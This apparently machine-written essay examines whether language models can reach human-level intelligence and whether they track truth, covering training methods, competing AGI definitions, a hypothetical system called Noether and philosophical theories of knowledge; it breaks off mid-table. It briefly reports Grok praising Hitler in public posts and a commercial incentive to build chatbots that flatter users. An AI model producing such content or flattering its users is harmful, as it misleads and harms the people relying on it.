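# Can language models reach and surpass human-level intelligence, and do they track truth?

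## How language models are trained, and the argument that they aim at plausibility

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok run on such models. People use them to answer questions, write programs and do mathematics. Several of the companies that build them want to reach human-level intelligence, which roughly means matching people across the whole range of cognitive tasks.

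Whether language models can reach human-level intelligence is disputed. One common reason for doubt is how they are trained. A network that learns to continue text learns what people are likely to write, which can be false. On this view, larger networks and more data make the text more convincing but no more accurate. Opponents reply that a network must learn a good deal about what a text describes to predict it well, and that later training and outside tools provide checks that prediction alone lacks. The two sides met in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* debate between Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, the lead author of the 2023 paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence".

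### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given a sequence of tokens, the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For the prompt "The capital of Turkey is", a model might give "Ankara" a probability of 0.70, "Istanbul" 0.12 and "a" 0.05 (as the start of "a city of several million people"), and spread the remaining 0.13 over thousands of other tokens. These figures are illustrative.

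A separate rule then picks one token from the list. If the rule always takes the top entry, the answer is always Ankara. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, Istanbul comes out about one time in eight. The program adds the chosen token to the prompt, runs the model again, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from any one sample of its output. The distinction matters here because a model that puts most of its probability on the true answer can still produce a false one.

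During training, the right answer is whatever token came next in the source document. If the document has "Ankara", the model incurs a small penalty (the negative logarithm of 0.70). If a travel blog mistakenly has "Istanbul", the penalty is larger, and the adjustment makes "Istanbul" more probable in that context. Turkey's actual capital affects training only through what people wrote about it. The model usually gets the capital right because most writers do.

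### Pretraining, post-training and tools

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, repeats this exercise over a very large body of text and, increasingly, images and other material. Lin explains that the resulting model approximates how language continues in any given context, including contexts that appear nowhere in the training data, rather than storing a table of replies. At the end of training, the developer freezes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. The model then learns nothing from its conversations unless the developer trains it again.

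Post-training covers everything after that. OpenAI's (2022) announcement of ChatGPT described the method used at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI tuned a model on them. Trainers then ranked several replies to the same message. OpenAI used these rankings to build a reward model, a second network that scores replies roughly as the trainers would, and adjusted the first model towards replies with high scores. A more recent method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the trainers' judgment with an automatic check, such as a unit test for a program or a comparison with the known answer to a problem. Lin warns against thinking of post-training as a filter on top of an unchanged core, because it changes the same weights that hold the model's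 knowledge and skills.

Developers give a trained model tools by connecting it to other software. The software treats some of the model's output as commands to search the web, query a database or run code. It then puts the result into the next prompt, and the model continues from there. ChatGPT had no such connection when it was released. MIT Technology Review (2022) reported that OpenAI had a separate model, WebGPT, that could look up information and cite its sources, and that the company might add this ability to ChatGPT within months. Commercial assistants now routinely search the web.

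### The model and the system around it

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "LLM" for two different things, so two people can make opposite claims about LLMs and both be right. The bare language model is the pretrained network with its fixed weights. The language-model system is that network together with its post-training, tools, memory and checking programs. A bare model asked for last night's football scores can only continue the text in a likely way, but a system with web search can look them up.

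Lin argues that the slogan "just autocomplete" correctly describes the training objective but is mistaken for a description of the deployed product. He finds the same mistake in the publishing policy of the Association for Psychological Science, which warns that language models can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". That may be true of a given output, but he would first ask which prompts and tools someone used to produce it, and how they checked it against primary sources.

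The opposite mistake is to define the system too broadly. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) calls the unit of analysis an "arrangement", which consists of a language model and whatever records, tools, sensors, checkers or reviewers are active for a particular task. The boundary of an arrangement is causal. A library that the software cannot query falls outside it, because nothing in the library can correct the output. Without some such limit, every chatbot would get credit for all of human science.

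### From stochastic parrots to plausibility engines

The modern doubt began as a claim about meaning. Reynolds recounts a thought experiment that Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020, in which two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages by underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the messages and tries to pass for one of the correspondents, though it has never seen either island. Bender and Koller concluded that the octopus's replies have no connection to what the two people are talking about.

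A year later, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) applied the point to language models. They argued that training data contain only linguistic form, so a model has no access to meaning, and readers supply the apparent meaning themselves because they habitually read intentions into text. They therefore called a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they tend to combine. They discussed truth less than the paper's reputation suggests, and mostly as a matter of responsibility, since synthetic text can enter a conversation without any person or organisation being accountable for its claims. The paper also covered bias, the documentation of training data and misdirected research effort, and Lin observes that the phrase became a general theory of language models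 only after people detached it from that context.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested the strong form of the claim, that superficial word statistics explain everything a model does. They described the rules of invented languages in plain English and gave no examples of correct output. The rules combined rare and unattested features, so familiar word patterns often pointed to the wrong answer. The researchers tested five model set-ups, including GPT-4o and a Llama model without instruction tuning, and collected 50 outputs from each for every rule. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and some outputs on the translation tasks matched the answer key exactly. Performance varied widely, and these are first results from a larger project. But the strong claim is that models *cannot* do this, so a few clear successes, even from ageing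 models, are enough to refute it. The experiment does not settle whether models track truth, because a system can work out what an unusual instruction means, follow it, and still assert something false about the world.

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts on the social network X. Three days later, the New York Times columnist Zeynep Tufekci denied in *Musk's Chatbot Started Spouting Nazi Propaganda. That's Not the Scariest Part* (2025) that language models are "truth seekers or reasoning machines" and called them "plausibility engines". She blamed bad training data, but also argued that even a model trained only on the best peer-reviewed science could generate only plausible output, which is not always true.

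That last step moves the fault from the data to the objective. It is also the weakest part of the column. She argues persuasively that system prompts (standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot), fine-tuning, and the commercial incentive to build chatbots that flatter their users do not reliably steer a model. But she does not consider training against checked answers, or systems that test their own output.

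### The argument in four premises

In *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*, Singal reports the researcher David Manheim's complaint that people often use these slogans without saying what follows from them. Manheim wrote a paper to separate the different arguments that "stochastic parrot" can stand for. The argument that bears on human-level intelligence runs as follows.

1. Training rewards plausible text, meaning text that is likely to occur in its context.
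2. Plausibility and truth come apart.
3. Nothing in later training or in use makes the system track truth, meaning give answers that would differ if the facts differed.
4. Human-level performance in every domain requires truth-tracking.

Therefore systems built on language models cannot reach human-level performance in every domain.

Both sides accept the first premise as a description of pretraining. The argument depends mostly on the third, which is too strong as worded, since one tool that makes one answer depend on the facts would refute it. A weaker premise would be enough. Because the conclusion concerns *every* domain, a defender needs just one in which people perform well only by tracking truth and no training or tool lets the system do the same. A coding assistant that repairs its program after a failed test therefore refutes premise 3 as worded but not the conclusion. Refuting the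 conclusion would require showing that comparable checks exist in other domains, such as medicine or history.

In *The AI reasoning myth*, an opinion piece in the Western Standard, Gleb Lisikh accepts nearly all of the argument and holds that no amount of scaling turns a pattern predictor into a truth-seeker. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an academic defence of the first three premises, arguing that language models follow patterns of association in text and do not track truth conditions. Tufekci also asserts those three premises but makes no forecast about human-level machines.

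Bender takes neither side on whether language models will match or surpass human intelligence, although people often cite her for the conclusion that they won't. Bender and Inie (2026) write in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that even flawless execution of a task people associate with intelligence would not make a system intelligent. This objection would still apply to a machine that outperformed people at everything, so it cannot be a prediction that no such machine will exist.

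Among the opponents, Lin denies premise 3 because a deployed system can combine the model with retrieval and verification. Reynolds denies it for systems with ongoing access to new evidence but largely grants it for a model that works from text alone. Such a model inherits the corrections of past writers but cannot register changes in the facts after training. Zimmerman and colleagues weaken premise 2 by arguing that people are more likely to write a sentence if it is true, though mood, tone and habit also influence them, so a sentence's plausibility is some evidence of its truth. Bubeck, judging by the title of his 2023 paper, sees the beginnings of general intelligence in language models. Anyone who expects those beginnings to grow to human level in every domain has to reject premise 3 or premise 4.

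Some of the evidence for premise 3 is out of date. In 2022 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers, and gave as one reason that reinforcement learning had "currently no source of truth". MIT Technology Review said at the time that there was no way to train a language model to tell fact from fiction. Training now has a limited source of truth for problems with checkable answers, but for most questions about the world it still relies on raters or on the text itself.

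Tools are the harder case for the defenders. In El Español's interview *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender doubted that links to sources solve the problem, because a source may be unreliable and a reader who never clicks cannot know whether the answer agrees with it. Both points are fair, but they concern how far a reader should trust the answer, and a retrieved document can change the answer whether or not anyone clicks on it. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* makes the blunter objection that a system with retrieval becomes "more convincing rather than more knowing". This seems right in some cases and wrong in others. When a model produces a citation because similar-looking citations are common, nothing in the process depends on whether the cited work exists. When a system writes a function, runs it and revises it after a compiler error, the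 final code does depend on a fact, whether or not this counts as knowing. This contrast, which is Reynolds's, suggests that premise 3 will hold for some tasks and fail for others.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that longer written reasoning can make a model's falsehoods look better supported, and so harder for users to spot, but can also help detect errors in certain complex tasks.

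Lisikh grants that calculators, databases and retrieval improve a system's outputs, but says they leave the underlying architecture unchanged. This concession weakens his side's case more than he acknowledges, because premise 4 is about performance, and performance consists of outputs. He anticipates the reply that the method is irrelevant if the answers are true, and calls it a dangerous myth. In his view, a conclusion deserves trust only if it comes from deduction or from observation of the world. That may be a good rule for deciding what to believe, but to show that it limits what a system can do, he would also have to argue that answers reached in any other way will eventually go wrong where human answers would not.

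Even someone who rejects the whole argument can doubt that language models will reach human level in every area. According to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), language models have matched or beaten people on diverse language tasks but remain fragile on many cognitive tasks, where their performance suffers from minor changes that would not trouble a person. This doubt concerns generalisation, meaning success on tasks that differ from those in the training data, and would remain even if the models had learned only from true sentences.

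## What counts as human-level, and as surpassing people in every domain

The plausibility argument ends with a claim about human-level performance in every domain. Whether that claim is true depends on which people a system has to match, on which tasks, and with what help. Most of the literature discusses human-level performance as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compared prominent definitions of AGI and concluded that three of the most cited recent ones measure different quantities, so they can't be competing estimates of the same quantity.

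### Five standards

In their *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) set the most permissive of the five standards compared here. They start by informally defining a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. Erika Johnson, describing the comment for the University of California, writes that they look for breadth across mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and for strong performance in each. A system need not be perfect, master everything, work like a brain or exceed people. The group sets no numerical threshold because they think any exact one would be arbitrary.

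*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets numerical thresholds for depth of performance. In its "Levels of AGI", a system is Competent at a task if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, Expert at the 90th percentile, Exceptional at the 99th and Superhuman if it outperforms everyone. The lowest level, Emerging, means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Competent AGI must reach the Competent level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues don't specify how many tasks count as "most", though they expect a very high percentage short of 100. They rated ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals as Emerging AGI. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing. They propose five grades of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how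 varied those tasks are.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares a system with a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities at up to 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI. The abilities are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Hallucination, which means confidently stating plausible falsehoods, affects the score only as one part of memory retrieval, where both models got 4% out of a possible 10%.

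François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so ARC Prize, the organisation behind his ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. A developer can produce skill at a given task with enough training data, so a high score alone doesn't show how the system would cope with a problem nobody anticipated. Chollet's measure accounts for the knowledge a system starts with, how much practice it has had, and how much the test differs from that practice. If two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new card game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

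The last standard is about jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel about a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system can cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. It is compared with professionals as they performed in 2025, so any gains they have since made by using AI don't raise the standard.

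### One system, five verdicts

Suppose a company builds a system called Noether. It proves theorems that the best living mathematicians cannot prove. It writes, programs, reads images and holds conversations better than nine in ten people who do these things for a living. But it learns badly on the job. It retains nothing when a session ends, and within a session it needs hundreds of corrections to learn an office procedure that a new colleague learns in a morning. It also has no body and controls no robot.

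| Standard | Verdict on Noether | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Generally intelligent | It has breadth and depth, and slow learning does not disqualify it |
| Morris and colleagues | Superhuman at mathematics, but probably not Competent AGI | It cannot learn new skills competently |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | At most 90%, so not AGI | It scores zero for long-term memory storage |
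| ARC Prize | Not AGI | It learns far less efficiently than people |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Not AGI | It fails in any occupation where more than a tenth of the tasks depend on learning as one goes |

The second row includes "probably" because Morris and colleagues call learning a key prerequisite for generality but leave open whether a system must pass every task of that kind.

Noether scores no higher in mathematics than GPT-5 did on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, because that scale stops at what a well-educated adult can do. Noether's total of 90% looks close to AGI, but Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that such totals mean much. He asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent at all, whatever it scores elsewhere. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents a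 Google DeepMind framework that avoids the problem by reporting a profile instead of a total. It lists ten faculties, such as reasoning, memory and social cognition, and gives the share of a human sample that the system outperforms on each. Noether would rank near the top in reasoning and near the bottom in learning. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty to struggle in at least some real-world settings.

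Noether's lack of a body doesn't count against it under any of the five standards. Morris and colleagues think physical ability would make a system more general but don't require it, and the Forecasting Research Institute counts only non-physical tasks. A body would matter under the tests proposed in 2022 by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, which included cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. Anyone who predicts that AI will surpass people "in every domain" should therefore say whether that includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing.

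If the company gave Noether a lasting memory and a human rate of learning, all five verdicts could become positive. The Forecasting Research Institute's would still be negative if an hour of Noether's work cost six times a professional's wage, though that price would reflect the cost of chips and electricity much more than Noether's abilities.

Aguilera Briones did a similar exercise with real systems, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under a performance-based definition. It did not pass under the definitions based on learning efficiency or a psychometric score (the Hendrycks approach), and it could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones worked alone in choosing and scoring the definitions,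 so the exercise still needs an independent check.

### Better than the average person, the best expert, or everyone at everything

Whether a system is "better than the average person" depends heavily on which people it is compared with. The median adult knows no Hungarian, so a system that knows fifty words is above average. Morris and colleagues would compare it only with people who speak the language. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, given the same instructions and tools as the system. They would also test the whole system rather than the model alone, though they admit this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

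A system that did better than the average person on every test would also be unusual by human standards, because few people are above the median at everything. If ten abilities were unrelated, one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities are positively correlated, so the real share is higher. It would be one in eleven if scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5.

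Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists call this tendency general intelligence, and looks for it in language models. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, a single factor explained 90% of the variation in scores, compared with a typical 40 to 60% in people. This is partly because later models are better at everything. On a set of four benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when models specialised in reasoning arrived. The last group contains only four models, so the fall is only suggestive. If it is real, a model's skill at mathematics has become a poorer guide to what else it can do.

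"Better than the best expert" is a claim about one field at a time, and narrow programs met it years ago. Morris and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is less demanding here than it sounds. A system could satisfy all of it while one lawyer in ten remained better at law. (A footnote in the same post paraphrases the definition as outperforming "top human performance", which is a different and much higher bar.)

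Morris and colleagues use the term "artificial superintelligence" for a system that is better than everyone at everything. No person has come close to this, and Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly exclude it from human level because they compare a system with an individual, not with the combined skills of all educated people. A superintelligence also has to be one system, so a firm that owns a protein model, a chess engine and a theorem prover doesn't yet have one. Under the whole-system approach of Burnell and colleagues, though, a language model that reliably called on all three would get credit for what they can do.

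These distinctions determine what the plausibility argument can rule out. Its defenders need only one domain where success depends on truth, and that would be enough to rule out superintelligence. If the domain were an occupation, it could also rule out AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it. It would not prevent a model from meeting the standard of Chen and colleagues, who ask for "almost all" tasks, so the argument could be sound and Chen and colleagues' conclusion could still be true.

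### The case that human-level AI is already here

Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, quotes Chen and colleagues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* as saying that nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand, so "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving". No single test proves that someone understands, but evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues apply the same rule to machines. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. Chen and colleagues think general intelligence best accounts for what current models do.

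Johnson sets out the three tiers into which they sort the evidence:

- The Turing-test tier asks for basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier asks for gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier asks for revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

In February 2026 they held that leading models had met the first two tiers. For conversation, Johnson cites a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual people. Their standard leaves out the third tier because hardly any person would pass it.

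Much of the comment answers objections. Chen and colleagues say that hallucination is becoming less common and wouldn't disqualify a system anyway, because people also have false memories and state them with confidence. This is a fair point about the definition, since a witness who misremembers a car's colour can still have general intelligence. But Elisa Freschi, commenting on Daily Nous, replied that models make mistakes of a completely different type from human ones, and the comparison with human memory doesn't address that. If models err where no competent person would, coworkers can't guard against the errors in the usual ways, and performance over a whole job may be worse than the error rate suggests.

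Chen and colleagues set a less demanding standard for world models, meaning internal representations of how things are and work. They say a system has one if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. For example, a system that can work out how the tides would change if the Moon were twice as far away has, to that extent, a world model. Ali Hasan objected on Daily Nous that this conflicts with John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment about someone who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and gives sensible answers without understanding any of them. Chen and colleagues don't discuss the thought experiment.

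Their test is also easy to confuse with truth-tracking. It measures whether a model can reason about hypothetical facts, whereas truth-tracking requires the model's answers to change when the facts do. A model may pass by correctly describing what would follow if Turkey moved its capital to Izmir. But if Turkey then really moved it, the same model, with fixed weights and no access to news, would still answer "Ankara".

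They concede that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of data. They answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays no worse than one who took a single year. That answer holds for how well the two play chess, but not for how well they would do at a game new to both, because after a month the fast learner would probably be winning. Noether has the same limitation in an office, where it excels at what it already knows but struggles with each new procedure.

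Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, since people would call an alien intelligent even if it talked to us only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story noticed that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it human-centred bias when a critic mentions a human ability such as controlling movement.

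### Performance, mechanism and the look-up table

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and colleagues confuse performance with intelligence and reach their conclusion by redefining AGI. They say the term has historically meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, but its history is more mixed. One early description, quoted by Burnell and colleagues, does require the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. However, Morris and colleagues report that Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, which is close to the definition in *Nature*. Marcus also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which measures performance on tests, though on a much wider range of them.

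Their argument about the evidence is stronger. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and developers increasingly train on the tests or closely similar material, so a model that scores high may do worse when conditions change modestly. In medical studies they cite, models still answered correctly after researchers removed key information from the questions, which suggests that the models weren't using it. Their performance also became unstable when the cases changed slightly. Some of the other evidence is dated, such as the 2023 analyses cited for the claim that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job.

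They also argue that the same behaviour can come from different processes. Psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs containing people, and the birds succeeded on new pictures, but nobody credits the birds with the concept of a person on that basis. They also describe a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The final classifications often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give confident verdicts. They present this as a case of similar outputs coming from different processes. But confidence is also an output, so the study found a difference in behaviour. Chen and colleagues should count that difference against the models by their own method, and better training might reduce it.

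In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects to comparing people and models only by their behaviour, as if both were black boxes. He argues that we formed the concept of intelligence from human beings, without fully understanding how their minds produce behaviour. But we know how language models work, he says, because engineers built them to predict tokens. He thinks this mechanism is enough to explain the models' behaviour without appealing to intelligence.

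The asymmetry is real, but "it predicts tokens" explains less than Vannacci's argument requires. It is equally true of a small model that can't add and a large one that wins olympiad medals, so it can't explain the difference between them. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Vannacci would accept a system as generally intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. This is a strange condition, because any system would stop counting as intelligent once science fully explained it. So would humans once neuroscience was complete, unless they are exempt because the concept began with them.

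On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised an older objection, that intelligence isn't the same as intelligent behaviour because something without intelligence could produce the same behaviour. His example is a table that lists every possible typed conversation with a sensible reply beside each. A program that looked up the current conversation and printed the reply would pass any typed test, but Maudlin says nobody would call the program at all intelligent, only its programmers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, conversations of just 100 tokens would require 10^500 rows, while the visible universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossible to build but says this doesn't matter, because his point is conceptual.

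This refutes the informal definition in *Nature* if the definition is read strictly and confined to typed tasks. It weakens the inference less. Chen and colleagues can answer that stored replies best explain the table's success but can't explain a language model's, because its weights are far too small to hold them. Maudlin responds that language models prove an unintelligent system can have generally good outputs without being bigger than the universe. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

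His other point is harder to dismiss. An inference to the best explanation has to use all the available evidence, including where the behaviour came from. A shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but not after learning that the shop may stock skilful imitations. Large engineering teams trained language models on human writing, so an insightful paragraph from a model is weaker evidence of insight than the same paragraph from an unaided person.

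It is unclear how much weaker the evidence is. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing 2024) discusses a rule, recommended by some scientists, that behaviour is no evidence at all of a cognitive ability unless some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. The fruit example doesn't support such a strict rule, because a wary shopper can cut the apple open, taste it, and become confident again.

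### Which disagreements are about words

Some people on both sides would keep arguing even if they agreed on what a system would do in every possible situation. Maudlin would, because his table is designed to behave exactly like an intelligent correspondent. Vannacci would too. People would also still disagree about the original meaning of "AGI" and whether a system that makes confident mistakes should be called "intelligent". These disagreements are about how to use a word or what underlies the behaviour, so no test score can settle them. A reply to the *Nature* comment on a philosophy blog, *Turing cycles*, describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of related abilities, so that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another.

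The record of how systems perform would settle other disagreements. Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect current systems to perform worse when conditions differ from the tests, and to depend on people to set their tasks and correct their work. The plausibility argument can also be checked against the record, at least in the form that bears on human-level performance, since it predicts failures in domains where nothing ties the answers to the facts. By contrast, someone could accept Maudlin's objection in full and still expect language models to outperform people at every job.

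The dispute between Chollet and Chen and colleagues is partly about words and partly about facts. Both sides could agree that Noether needs hundreds of corrections where a person needs three, and still disagree about whether to call it less intelligent or merely slow. But Chollet's standard also rests on the expectation that skill gained from data will fail on new problems. If Noether handled unfamiliar problems as well as people do, that expectation would be wrong however intelligence is defined.

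## What it means to track truth

According to premise 3 of the plausibility argument, nothing in later training or in use makes a language-model system track truth. People use "tracking truth" for at least four different things:

- reliability, which means that most of a system's answers are true
- sensitivity, which means that an answer would have been different if the fact had been different
- corrective control, the ability to notice that an answer conflicts with the facts and to revise it
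- caring about truth, which is an attitude

Something can easily have some of these four without the others. A thermometer is sensitive to temperature but has no attitudes, and many conscientious doctors in 1750 cared about truth but still prescribed bleeding. So showing that a language model lacks one of the four doesn't show that it lacks the others.

### Reliability

Philosophers called reliabilists explain knowledge in terms of reliability. Their broad idea, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Explanations*, is that a person's true belief is knowledge if a reliable mechanism generated it.

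Reliability is the share of answers that are correct, so it depends on which questions we count. A clock that stopped at noon is right for two of the 1,440 minutes in a day, but someone who only looks at it at noon will find it right every time. Reynolds points out that the same difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem, affects claims about AI. Suppose a system with access to clinical guidelines does well on a medical test. We'll expect it to do well on a question that depends on measurements from a particular patient if we describe it as "answering medical questions reliably", but not if we describe it as "answering reliably from guidelines".

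A high score also doesn't show why the answers are right. An encyclopaedia printed in 2015 still gives good figures for river lengths, mostly because rivers change slowly. It would score just as well on a test of stable facts whether or not anyone could still correct it.

### Sensitivity

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a theory of knowledge in 1981 that builds in a connection between belief and fact. For any statement *p* and person *S*, *S* knows that *p* if and only if:

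1. *p* is true.
2. *S* believes *p*.
3. If *p* were false, *S* would not believe *p*.
4. If *p* were true, *S* would believe *p*.

*Where Tracking Loses Traction* (Barrington, 2020) explains how to read the last two conditions. Condition 3, called sensitivity, is about the situations where *p* is false that are otherwise most like the actual one. Condition 4, called adherence, is about nearby situations where *p* is still true, so a belief that just happens to be right in the actual situation doesn't satisfy it. A smoke alarm that never sounds without a fire, but sounds in only half of all fires, has something like sensitivity without adherence.

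Nozick amended the conditions because of a case about a grandmother. She sees her grandson running around and correctly believes that he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him at home and told her he was fine, so she would have believed it anyway. She fails condition 3, yet she clearly knows. Nozick's solution was to hold fixed the method *M* by which the person forms the belief:

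- Condition 3 becomes: if *p* were not true and *S* used *M* to decide whether *p*, *S* would not believe, via *M*, that *p*.
- Condition 4 becomes: if *p* were true and *S* used *M* to decide whether *p*, *S* would believe, via *M*, that *p*.

The grandmother's method was to look at the boy. If he had been ill when she looked at him, she would have noticed, so she passes the test.

Barrington objects that Nozick gives no principled way to describe the method. The grandmother's method could be "eyesight" or "looking at her grandson". If it is "watching her grandson dash about", then he also dashes about in the imagined situation where he is ill, and she can't tell that he is. A description that includes all the evidence makes every belief insensitive. Whether a frozen language model (one whose weights no longer change) is sensitive to anything therefore depends on how its method is described.

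Barrington gives 13 counterexamples to the theory. In one, a patient chooses a medical test that a mass of evidence has discredited, but by an extraordinary coincidence the test is accurate. The patient's belief about the disease tracks the truth, but it seems wrong to call it knowledge. Counterexamples like this matter less here because the dispute is about performance, and the patient does get the right diagnosis.

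Nozick's conditions also require a belief, and it is unclear what counts as one in a language model. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model believes a statement, such as that Berlin is the capital of Germany, if it has high confidence in it relative to alternatives such as Hamburg. The paper also notes that a model may complete one sentence about the German capital with "Berlin" and a reworded version with "Hamburg", so it can be hard to say which it believes. For a dispute about performance, it is simpler to replace the belief with the system's answer.

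### Corrective control

An ordinary thermometer responds to the temperature of a room. If it starts to read two degrees too high, though, it has no means of finding out. Reynolds's term for what it lacks is corrective control. He attributes this to the whole arrangement of model, tools and reviewers, and breaks it down into five features:

- Target access: changes in the relevant facts reach the arrangement.
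- Detectability: the arrangement can register a conflict between its answer and a standard it can consult.
- Independence: the check doesn't merely repeat the original error.
- Attribution: the conflict is specific enough to show what needs changing.
- Effective uptake: the arrangement can make a change for the better in time.

An arrangement needs some of each, and they have to form one connected path. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a separately calibrated monitor that correctly detects drift and raises an alert, which everybody ignores. Only uptake is missing, but without it the drift is never corrected.

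Corrective control is a capacity, and the number of corrections a system makes is a poor measure of it, because an excellent system may rarely need to revise anything and a bad one may revise constantly and make its answers worse. Reynolds would instead measure how often a system repairs wrong answers and how often it interferes with right ones.

He also distinguishes live connections to the facts from those a model inherits through past writers' corrections. What the model inherits depends on what those writers were correcting towards, since propagandists also revise their texts, but to fit a party line. A connection is live only if a *new* discrepancy can affect the answer. Training against verifiable rewards meets this condition while the checker is running, but the finished model doesn't. For example, a model that learned arithmetic from a checker still can't check whether today's sales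 figure is right.

So far, Reynolds offers a framework and some predictions. For example, he predicts that retrieval will mainly help with medical questions that guidelines can answer, and that measuring tools will mainly help with questions about a particular patient. If retrieval alone helped equally with both kinds of question, that would be evidence against his distinction between the two routes. He has proposed an experiment to test this but has not reported running it.

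### Caring about truth

Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay "On Bullshit" is about people who don't care whether what they say is true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes the essay's central passage, which contrasts bullshit with lies. A liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them. A bullshitter may say nothing false, but he misrepresents his purpose by pretending that he is trying to describe things as they are.

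Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it the wonderful place it is. He doesn't know or care whether this is true. He doesn't even care whether the audience believes it, as long as they think he is sincere. Frankfurt considered this kind of bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lying, because a liar has to pay attention to the truth to steer people away from it.

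### Six cases

The table applies the four senses to six cases. The thermometer is an ordinary one that nobody checks, the encyclopaedia is a printed copy, and the student is taking an oral exam on a book he hasn't read.

| Case | Reliable? | Sensitive? | Corrective control? | Cares about truth? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped clock | No, unless people look only at the right moment | No | No | No |
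| Thermometer | Yes, within its range | Yes | No | No |
| Encyclopaedia | Yes, on stable facts | Only to facts from before it went to press | No | No, though its editors may |
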